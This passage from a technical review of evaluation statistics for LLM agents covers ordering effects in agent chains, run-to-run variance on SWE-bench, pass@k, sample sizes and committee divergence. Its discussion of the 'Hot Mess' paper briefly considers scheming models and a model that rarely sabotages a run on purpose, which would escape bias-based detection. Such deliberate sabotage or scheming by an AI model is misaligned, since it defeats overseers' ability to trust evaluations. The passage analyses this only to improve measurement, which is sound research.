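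The shares of variance also depend on which models and prompts the researchers chose. The "most creative person" prompt cut the average number of ideas from 58 to 20, but prompts explained only 4% of the variance in fluency, partly because the models differed even more, with averages from 11 to 158 ideas. Averages over models can also hide opposite effects. The ban on colons lowered Gemini 3 Pro's originality from 4.03 to 3.82 and raised GPT-5.2's from 3.50 to 3.65. These results come from one creative task, and the shares could be quite different for code or refusals. But a third of the variance in fluency came from sampling, so a researcher who runs each prompt only once could easily mistake chance for an effect of the prompt.

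### Changing the order of the agents

Reordering the agents in a chain keeps their instructions the same but changes what each of them reads. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,760 synthetic loan applications, covering every combination of 12 names, 5 credit scores, 4 visa statuses, 3 incomes, 4 ages and 2 loan sizes. Four agents ran on the same model in different roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision.

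Four agents can be arranged in 24 orders. The researchers ran all 24 with two Llama models and eight of them with a Qwen model. For comparison, they ran a parallel version in which the four roles judged each application independently and a fifth agent combined their recommendations.

| Approval rate | Orders tested | Lowest | Highest | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
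| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | not given |

The paper reports these ranges inconsistently. The lowest and highest rates here come from the summary table in its appendix. The main text gives 67% to above 95% for small models and a range of 14 points for 70B models, and a figure caption gives 97.8% as the small Llama model's maximum.

Approval rates tended to be lower when the risk manager or the regulator spoke early. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and report no repeated runs, but chance can't explain differences this large. Even if every decision were a coin toss, the standard error of an approval rate over 5,760 applications would be

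$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5760}} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. The approval rates don't show how many individual decisions changed, however. Each reordering can also change both who speaks first and who decides. Keeping the same agent last and reordering only the other three would separate the two effects.

In the parallel version, speaking order cannot matter because none of the four roles reads another's output, though the order in which the fifth agent reads their recommendations still could. But with the small model, the parallel committee hardly distinguished between good and bad risks, approving 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others. The chain, averaged over its speaking orders, had approved 73% of low scorers and 88% of high scorers. The 70B model did better in parallel, approving 75% of low scorers and 90% of high scorers.

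Bajaj and colleagues also claim that larger models defer more to earlier speakers, and that order therefore matters more as models grow. But in their table, the range shrinks from 59 points with the 3B model to about 22 with the 70B model, which suggests that order matters less. As evidence of deference, they report that agents agreed roughly 90% of the time with small models and over 99.9% with large ones, but they give no table for these figures.

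Four copies of a capable model may agree often because they have read the same application, not because they defer to each other. The four independent judgements in the parallel version would show how often they agree without reading each other's answers, but the researchers don't report this. Larger models could also defer more and still depend less on order. If every later agent copied the first, the approval rate would be the first agent's own rate, so the order would matter only as much as agents in different roles would have disagreed on their own.

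This position paper gives detailed results for three models from 2024 on one synthetic task. They show that order can change approval rates by more than 20 points, but they are too limited to establish a trend with model size.

### A small worked design

Suppose a company uses a chain of four agents to decide whether employees may see customer records. Three agents advise and the fourth decides. A tester collects 40 past requests and prepares 20 variants of each:

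- nine rewordings
- six format changes, which alter about as many tokens as the rewordings
- five new speaking orders, which are all the remaining orders of the three advisers when the deciding agent stays last.

The tester runs the original and each variant five times with new seeds. That makes 40 × 21 × 5 = 4,200 runs.

Chance alone will change some decisions. If the chain approves a request with probability $p$, two runs of the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ that is 18%. If a variant changes the probability to $q$, a run of the original and a run of the variant disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average disagreement within each version leaves only the effect of the change:

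$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} = (p-q)^2$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the original and the variant disagree 42% of the time. Runs of the original disagree with each other 18% of the time and runs of the variant 48%, for an average of 33%. The 9-point difference between 42% and 33% is $0.3^2$, so the variant has changed the probability of approval by 30 points. Five runs are too few to measure this difference well for a single request, but the tester can average it over all 40 requests and over each family.

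| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Runs of the original with each other | How often chance changes the decision |
| Original with rewordings | Whether wording matters beyond chance |
| Original with format changes, counting unreadable outputs separately | Whether the agents decide differently or the parser fails |
| Original with new speaking orders | Whether the advisers' order matters when the same agent always decides |
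| Approvals gained and approvals lost, within each family | Whether the changes push decisions in one direction or scatter them |

Counting gains and losses separately shows losses that a comparison of overall accuracy can miss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines robustness to rewording as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

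The tester can add one more change, such as a different name for the employee, and compare its effect with that of rewordings of the same size. The tester can also run the 15 rewordings and format changes on the deciding agent alone to find out whether the advisers make its decisions more or less stable.

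## Repeating one agent's run: where runs part and how many are needed

The design above runs every variant five times. Whether five is enough depends on how much a single agent's runs vary when the tester changes nothing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the source of the earlier example in which two runs parted at token 94, measured this on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark is a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent has to edit a project's code, and it succeeds if the project's automated tests then pass.

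The researchers tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two *scaffolds*, the programs that run the agent loop and supply the tools. These were nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they built themselves, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used in training. Each combination ran at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of the 500 tasks in every setup produced 3 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

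### How far the score moves

The table gives the average share of tasks solved over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
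| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. A developer who ran an agent once before a change and once after it could easily see a three-point "improvement" even if the change did nothing. The standard deviation is a better figure to report than the gap, because the gap tends to grow as more runs turn up more extreme scores. For ten draws from a normal distribution, the gap is about three standard deviations on average, which here comes to between 2.2 and 5.5 points.

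Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier, for the reasons given in the section on making a run identical. The standard deviation was higher in four of the six rows, but an estimate from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases could be chance.

DeepSWE solved fewer tasks at temperature 0. Its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. A tester who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have understated DeepSWE's ability by a third or more, and the scores would still have varied.

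### The first differing token

To find where runs part, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same task. If $t_k^i$ is the $k$-th token of run $i$, the first difference between runs $i$ and $j$ is at

$$\tau(i,j) = \min\{k : t_k^i \neq t_k^j\}$$

For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature of 1, and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the median moved from token 9 to token 32. These figures cover only pairs of runs that differed.

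The token-94 example comes from Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of `Paginator`, a class in the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages. After 93 identical tokens of reasoning, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run correctly guessed which file held the class and searched only that file, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, examined more of the code, found the right place and succeeded.

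The researchers present this as a tiny difference that cascaded into opposite outcomes. One pair of runs can't establish that, because each run involved many later choices, any of which might have decided the result. A direct test would freeze both runs just after token 94, continue each 50 times, and compare the success rates. Success counts of 20 and 40 would mean the difference in wording mattered, while about 30 for each would mean the failure came from something later.

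### Unstable tasks, stable averages

Two measures show how often an agent's result on the same task changes. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. To estimate them for a task that the agent solved in $c$ of $m$ runs, the tester considers every possible set of $k$ runs. The share of sets with at least one success gives pass@k, and the share with nothing but successes gives pass^k:

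$$\text{at least one success: } 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k} \qquad\quad \text{only successes: } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

Both measures are averaged over a benchmark's $N$ tasks. Suppose an agent solves one task in three of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 21 include no success, so the task's pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Its pass^5 is 0, because only three runs succeeded. For $k = 1$ both measures equal the ordinary average score.

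DeepSWE in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single run on average (pass@1). In a typical set of five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so it had mixed results on 37.4% and failed 47.1% every time. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, which leaves 27.1% of the tasks with mixed results.

pass@k is useful to a company that can retry and has a dependable way to recognise a good attempt. Where every attempt has to work, pass^k is the relevant figure. In a safety test, "success" may mean that the agent did something harmful, and an attacker with $k$ tries needs only one of them to work, so there pass@k measures the danger.

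It may seem odd that over a third of the tasks gave mixed results while the score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. The reason is that gains and losses on separate tasks mostly cancel. Suppose an agent always gets the same result on 250 of the 500 tasks and the other 250 are coin tosses. Two runs will disagree on about 125 tasks, a quarter of the benchmark. But the number of successes in 250 coin tosses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{250 \times 0.25} \approx 7.9$, which is only 1.6 points of the score. In general, if the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is

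$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\bar v}{N}}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

The published figures allow a check on whether this explains the spread. Write $v = p(1-p)$ for a single task. The probability that five runs give mixed results is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5 = 5v(1-v)$$

For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, this averages 0.374. Since $v$ is never more than 1/4, $\bar v$ must lie between 0.075 and 0.100, and independent variation would give the score a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points. The researchers measured 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the same calculation gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and they measured 1.1. Independent variation on each task can therefore explain nearly all of the spread.

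The spread between runs also has an upper limit, which falls as agents approach a perfect score. If an agent solves 95% of 500 tasks, variation between runs can't give its score a standard deviation above 1 percentage point.

A system for building data pipelines shows the same pattern. It gave the same result in every run on 78% of tasks, while its overall pass rate stayed within 4 points either way (Khurana, 2026, *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*).

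Small shifts in an average are easy to mistake for findings. In *CausalOdyssey*, Chen (2026) built a chain of four agents for diagnosing rare diseases, in which only one agent can change the ranking of candidate diseases. Removing the others still changed the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first, by up to 2.4 points. Chen attributed this to variation between reruns, because the design ruled out any other effect. If every agent could have influenced the ranking, the same shift might have been taken as proof that the removed agents were useful.

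### Whether longer runs vary more

The KTH researchers' measurements don't establish their conclusion, drawn from the early divergence, that longer trajectories amplify variance. When a model samples its tokens, two runs will almost certainly differ early, however long they last. If they pick the same token 87% of the time, for example, their median first difference is at token 5. The timing of the first difference also did not predict the spread in scores. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, temperature 0 delayed the median first difference from token 5 to token 56, but the standard deviation of the score stayed at 1.0. For Qwen3-32B, temperature 0 also delayed the first difference, but the standard deviation rose.

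Better evidence would come from runs that differ in length and little else. A tester could build versions of one task that need 10, 35 or 150 steps and run each version many times. Comparing the variance of pass-or-fail results would still mislead, because that variance, $p(1-p)$, depends on the success rate $p$. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, finishes 10 steps in 82% of runs, 35 steps in 49% and 150 steps in 5%. The variance rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.05, even though no step affects any other. The tester therefore has to compare versions with similar success rates or use a graded result.

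Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come closer to such a comparison. They wanted to know whether AI models fail by consistently producing the same wrong result or by scattering. They ran each question about 30 times and split the error into *bias*, the distance between the average result and the correct one, and *variance*, the scatter around the average. For SWE-bench Verified they recorded every automated test separately. If $y_{r,j}$ is 1 when run $r$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar y_j$ is the share of the $R$ runs that pass it, then for a task with $T$ tests

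$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(1-y_{r,j})^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_j(1-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(y_{r,j}-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Take a task with two tests. An agent that always passes one and always fails the other has an error of 0.5, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. An agent that passes each test half the time has the same error, but half of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

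The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. On exam questions, coding tasks and questions about safety-related behaviour, error-incoherence rose with the average length of the reasoning or the number of actions. But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each question's runs at their median length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, both on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and on SWE-bench Verified. This result is more convincing because the two halves were about equally accurate, and if the total error is the same, a larger share of variance means more variance.

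Deliberately giving models larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. An agent can't average its attempts in this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

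*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the split at the median length. A long chain of reasoning may make a plausible case for more of the answer options than a short one can, in which case the result reflects the questions and not the models. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since an agent may need more steps because it has made a mistake. Both objections weaken the claim that length itself produces the instability, though they matter little to a tester who only wants to predict which runs will be unstable. Settling the question requires an experiment that sets the length in advance instead of sorting finished runs.

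The larger dispute is about what the split implies for safety. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with tiny errors can score very high on it, and a model can have a large bias because it lacks ability, without having any wrong goal. RobertM also reads most of the results on model size as showing that incoherence stays the same or falls as models get larger. In the paper's tests, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, while on the hardest questions the trend was noisy and either flat or slightly rising. In replies to RobertM's post, the researchers agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications and revised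 it. They stood by the result on length, which RobertM had not disputed, and called it "extremely robust".

RobertM's objection to the ratio is strong for pass-or-fail tests. For a single test, the variance is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ and the error is $1-\bar y$, so their ratio, the error-incoherence, is the pass rate $\bar y$. A test that an agent fails in one run out of twenty has an error-incoherence of 95%, and the figure would be the same if the agent had sabotaged that one run on purpose. In the replies, one of the researchers argues that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause the same unwanted outcome. That holds if the model schemes in most runs, but not if it does so rarely.

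Someone who wants to know why an agent failed therefore has to intervene in the run. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes two interventions. The tester can put a safety-relevant fact back into the context just before the decision, to see whether the agent had lost track of it, or prompt the agent to gather more information before a risky step. Failures that persist after both changes would point to the model's values. The post reports no results from either test.

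### How many runs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether system A scores higher than system B on a fixed set of tasks, and runs each system $n$ times. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5% significance level, the tester accepts a difference as real when it exceeds $z_1 = 1.96$ of these standard deviations. To detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of cases, $\delta$ has to lie a further $z_2 = 0.84$ above that threshold:

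$$\delta = (z_1+z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, the median in the KTH study, and $\delta = 2$ points, this gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 2.25}{4} = 8.8$$

or 9 runs per system, which is 9,000 trajectories for two systems on 500 tasks. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36 runs. For a 5-point difference the formula gives 2 runs, but only if the tester already knows $\sigma$. Two scores are far too few to estimate it from.

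The results on individual tasks give a much better estimate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends using them, because the standard deviation of a handful of overall scores can be quite inaccurate. As in the earlier worked design, two runs disagree on a task with probability $2p(1-p)$, so if they disagree on a share $d$ of the $N$ tasks, then

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

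Two runs that disagree on 100 of 500 tasks imply a $\sigma$ of about 1.4 points. A tester can therefore use two pilot runs to estimate how many more are needed.

### More runs don't replace more tasks

The formula above treats the 500 tasks as the only ones that matter. That is right for an exam with published questions, to use one of Wang's examples. But most benchmarks stand in for a much larger class of tasks, and a different sample of 500 would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester runs each of $N$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

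$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\bar v}{K}\right)$$

where $\text{Var}(p)$ measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. Repetition shrinks only the second term.

For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, the published figures imply a standard error of 2.1 points after one run and about 1.7 after ten, and more runs could not bring it below about 1.6. Two common mistakes understate the uncertainty of the ten-run average. Counting only the variation between runs gives 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points, and treating the 5,000 results as independent gives 0.7.

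Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer is 1/4, and averaging over repeated runs can reduce it to 1/12. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance is still 1/4 but repeated runs can't reduce it.

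Comparisons between systems can do better if both attempt the same tasks. The tester takes the difference in score on each task and computes the standard error from those differences, so that tasks which are hard for both systems no longer add noise. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is

$$N = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\left(\omega^2 + \bar v_A/K + \bar v_B/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the true difference between the systems' success rates. When $\omega$ is 0, system A is better by the same amount on every task, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The table shows how many runs each system needs on 500 tasks to detect a 2-point difference, with $\sigma = 1.5$ for both.

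| $\omega$ (percentage points) | Runs per system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 76 |
| 20 | No number is enough |

Two versions of the same agent may have a small $\omega$. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as the randomness of the answers. With the same ratio, $\omega$ in this example would be about 8 points, and 12 runs would be needed.

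Unrelated models differ more from task to task. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, with one run each, the variance of the difference on a task is usually close to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the average score. By that rule, two models with scores and run-to-run variation like DeepSWE's would have an $\omega$ of roughly 16 to 28 points. A 2-point gap between them could not be detected reliably on these 500 tasks, however many times the runs were repeated. By the same rule, two published scores near 50%, each from a single run on 500 tasks, have to differ by about 4.4 points for the difference to be significant.

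Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be significant with neither method, 8 points with only one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Standard errors need a further correction when tasks are related. If a benchmark asks ten questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so the ten answers are not independent. *Clustered* standard errors account for this by adding the covariance between results from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Many SWE-bench tasks come from the same few software projects, so the ordinary standard error may be too small there too.

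Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which rely on a normal approximation, are unreliable below a few hundred data points. In the extreme case where an agent resists all 50 attacks in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a true attack success rate of up to about 6% would be compatible with that result.

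Many developers still don't do these calculations. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks used any statistical test. The same article adds that Anthropic has labelled some error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without stating whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, resampling within problems measures the variation between runs but not the variation from the choice of problems. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes clustered errors and sample sizes, and corrects for the false positives that arise when a tester compares many models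 at once.

The 4,200 runs in the four-agent design come from 40 requests, so each request, with all its variants and repeats, is one cluster. If the effect of rewording has a standard deviation of 20 points across requests, the average effect has a standard error of at least 20/√40 ≈ 3.2 points, however often the tester repeats the runs. After five runs of each variant, adding more requests would probably improve the estimate more than a sixth run of each variant would.

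## Measuring how far committee discussions drift apart

If every committee member states its preferences as numbers in every round, a tester can see when two discussions of the same case separate and how quickly. Comparing two runs of a coding agent gives only one yes-or-no answer, because each run ends in a pass or a fail. Shimao and colleagues measured this separation between committee discussions in a March 2026 study, which they later revised. In November, two of the three researchers published a follow-up on the single tokens at which discussions separate.

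### Five agents and twenty rounds

Each committee has five agents and discusses a policy question for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent receives the case description, a table of the committee's current state, and the latest 15 arguments. It then writes an argument and a line of preferences, such as 0.5 for option A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Ordinary code reads the numbers from that line and allows one automatic repair if the format is wrong.

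There are twelve cases, two each on immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance. Nearly all have three options, which the researchers tried to make about equally attractive. In case HL-01, for example, the committee decides whether a health system should be single-payer, have a public option, or regulate competing insurers. In some committees the members have roles. A Chair draws the arguments together, and the other four speak for welfare, rights, equity and security.

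### From preferences to a slope

The committee's position in round $t$ of run $r$ is the average of its members' preferences, written $\bar p_t^{(r)}$. With $R$ runs, the distance between discussions in that round is the average over all pairs of runs:

$$D(t) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left\lVert \bar p_t^{(i)} - \bar p_t^{(j)} \right\rVert_2$$

Suppose three runs are at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The distances between pairs are 0.14, 0.57 and 0.42, so $D$, the mean distance, is 0.38. With 20 runs and three options, $D$ has a maximum of 0.99, when every committee is completely certain and the runs are spread as evenly as possible over the options.

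Averaging over members hides how they are divided. Three members fully for A and two fully for B give the same average as five members who each lean 60 to 40 towards A. The distance between two such runs is zero, although one committee would vote three to two and the other five to zero.

Shimao and colleagues summarise the growth of the distance in one number, the slope $\lambda$ of a straight line fitted to $\log D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20. The fitted distance grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per round and doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda$ rounds.

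### Identical reruns, different wordings

The researchers ran two kinds of experiment, and $D(t)$ means something different in each. In the self-hosted experiment, all five agents run on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with greedy decoding on a single GPU. Exact reruns are identical, so their distance is zero in every round. $D(t)$ instead compares 20 runs, each on a different version of the case: the original, ten rewordings written by a language model, and nine changes of format. The researchers checked by hand that each version kept the numbers, options and constraints.

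The discussions still moved apart, with a positive slope in nearly all twelve cases, both with and without roles. In HL-01, rewordings alone and format changes alone each had this effect. Many of the changes also altered the final recommendation. Shimao and colleagues define *decision fragility* as one minus the share of versions that lead to the most common recommendation. A fragility of 0.60 means that only 8 of the 20 versions led to it. The highest possible value is 0.65, because one of the three options must get at least 7 of the 20 versions. Fragility was highest in HL-01 and in cases on basic income, carbon pricing and the ranking of social media posts. It was often lower when the members judged once without discussion.

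Every agent receives the case description again in every round, so rewording it changes the input to all 100 turns of the discussion. Shimao and colleagues describe the rewording as a change in the initial condition, but part of the growing distance could come from the new wording pushing the discussion in the same direction each time. Using the reworded text in round 1 and the original from round 2 onward would isolate the effect of the initial change.

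### Commercial models that differ on plain reruns

In the other experiment, the researchers sent the same prompts to commercial models about 20 times at temperature 0. Here $D(t)$ measures run-to-run variation, which comes from the companies' servers. The uniform committees used GPT-4.1-mini, and the mixed ones combined it with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini. The table shows the slopes for HL-01.

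| Committee | Slope | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

A doubling time of 31 rounds is longer than the discussion, so the distance in that committee never doubled. Roles and mixed models were each associated with a steeper slope, but the committee with both had a shallower slope than the mixed committee without roles.

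Another part of the study gives an idea of how uncertain these slopes are. On an immigration case, IM-01, the researchers tried eight temperatures from 0 to 0.7, with 20 runs each. They found no effect of temperature in the committee with roles, so its eight slopes are estimates of roughly the same quantity. They range from 0.040 to 0.097, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Without roles, the standard deviation is 0.010. If the HL-01 slopes are about as noisy, the gap between 0.0221 and 0.0541 is about one and a half standard deviations and could be chance. The gap between the two mixed committees could also be chance, but the gap between 0.0221 and 0.0947 is too large to be.

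Roles also have a less regular effect than HL-01 suggests. In Shimao and colleagues' table of all twelve cases at temperature 0, the slope is steeper with roles in six cases and flatter in the other six, although they write that a uniform committee without roles usually has the lowest divergence. The average slope is 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without them, but without IM-01 the averages are closer, at 0.033 and 0.027.

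The mixed committee's steep slope could also come from the individual models in it rather than from mixing them. On IM-01 without roles, an all-GPT-4.1-mini committee had a slope of 0.0045, the lowest of the five models tested, while an all-Gemini 2.5 Flash committee had a slope of 0.0693. Replacing four copies of GPT-4.1-mini, an unusually steady model, with other models could therefore raise the slope even if diversity had no effect. The right comparison would be between the mixed committee and uniform committees of each member model on the same case.

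Removing the Chair role had the clearest effect. The researchers kept all five agents but deleted the Chair's instructions. On IM-01, the slope fell from 0.084 to 0.030, and the share of runs ending in a decision other than the most common one fell from 45% to zero. When they deleted any other role instead, that share was between 25% and 50%. Removing the Chair had an effect in the same direction in all five cases tested, but the effect was strong only in IM-01 and HL-01.

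The Chair also changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while each of the other members did so less than once. A plausible explanation is that an agent told to reconcile the arguments follows whichever side is slightly ahead, and the others then read its summary. Without the role, however, the median time until three of the five members preferred the same option rose from 2 rounds to 16, so a committee that stopped after ten rounds would often have had no majority.

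### Reading the slope

Any rising curve gives a positive slope, so the slope alone doesn't show that the distance grows exponentially. The table gives the results of the same fit over rounds 3 to 20 for three simple processes in which all runs start identical.

| What happens to the distance between runs | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Each round adds random noise, and the discussion removes 10% of any existing difference | 0.017 |
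| Each round adds random noise, and the discussion leaves existing differences alone | 0.051 |
| The distance grows by the same amount every round | 0.102 |

(With noise alone, the distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The amount of noise doesn't affect the slope, since the fit uses the logarithm.)

Commercial servers add noise at every model call, so these processes are realistic for the reruns. A slope of 0.0221 is then compatible with a discussion that damps differences, and slopes of 0.0541 and 0.0519 are about what random wandering would produce. The mixed committee without roles had a slope of 0.0947, so its runs separated faster than random wandering would predict, but no faster than runs that drift apart at a steady speed. Shimao and colleagues acknowledge that the reruns are weaker evidence of growth from a small difference than the self-hosted experiment is,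 because noise is present from the start.

They also tested whether the slope on IM-01 could be due to chance by shuffling the order of the rounds within each run 2,000 times. The real slope was far above the shuffled ones. This confirms that the distance rises over time, but a random walk would pass the same test. Testing whether the growth is exponential would require fitting several curves to $D(t)$ and comparing them.

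The slope also depends on the starting distance. A committee whose distance rises from 0.04 to 0.20 has a slope of about 0.095, while one whose distance rises from 0.40 to 0.58 has a slope of about 0.022, although its runs end up nearly three times as far apart.

An experiment with six phrasings of IM-01 on the commercial service probably shows this effect. The slope across the phrasings was 0.030, well below the 0.084 for reruns of a single phrasing. The different phrasings may already have separated the runs by round 3, leaving less room for further growth. Four of the phrasings led to option A and two to option B, and Shimao and colleagues conclude that wording affects the outcome. But reruns with identical wording had disagreed at least as often, so this split is no evidence that wording mattered here. The self-hosted experiment, where reruns give identical results, is much better evidence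 that wording affects the outcome.

The six phrasings and the committee without a Chair had almost the same slope, but in one of them a third of the runs ended in a minority decision, and in the other none did. Testers using this method should therefore report the slope, the distance at the start and end, and how many runs reached each decision.

### Nudging a single token

The November follow-up by Shimao and Khern-am-nuai avoids the problem of a lasting change in wording, because it disturbs the committee only once. It uses a health-financing case with the same three options, Qwen2.5-7B again, and members without role instructions. The experiment went as follows:

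1. The researchers recorded a full discussion under greedy decoding.
2. They rebuilt one agent's turn and checked that it gave exactly the same tokens.
3. Among the first ten tokens of that turn, they picked two with a narrow margin, one with a medium margin and one with a wide margin.
4. While the model was computing the chosen token, they added a vector to its internal state in layer 27, late in the network.
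5. They let the model continue normally and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens.

If $h$ is the internal state, the nudge is $\Delta h = \epsilon \lVert h \rVert v$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. The nudge's size relative to the state is $\epsilon$, which took eight values from 0 to 1. The published subtotals break down the 604 changes at narrow-margin tokens by nudge size.

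| Size of the nudge | Text changed, narrow margin | Text changed, wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 (4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20%) | 0 of 320 |
| 1 | 334 of 640 (52%) | 0 of 320 |

Three quarters of the changes came from the two largest nudge sizes. A nudge of size 1 is as large as the internal state, whereas a single rounding in BF16 changes a number by at most 0.4%. More strikingly, the wide-margin tokens did not change even under the largest nudges.

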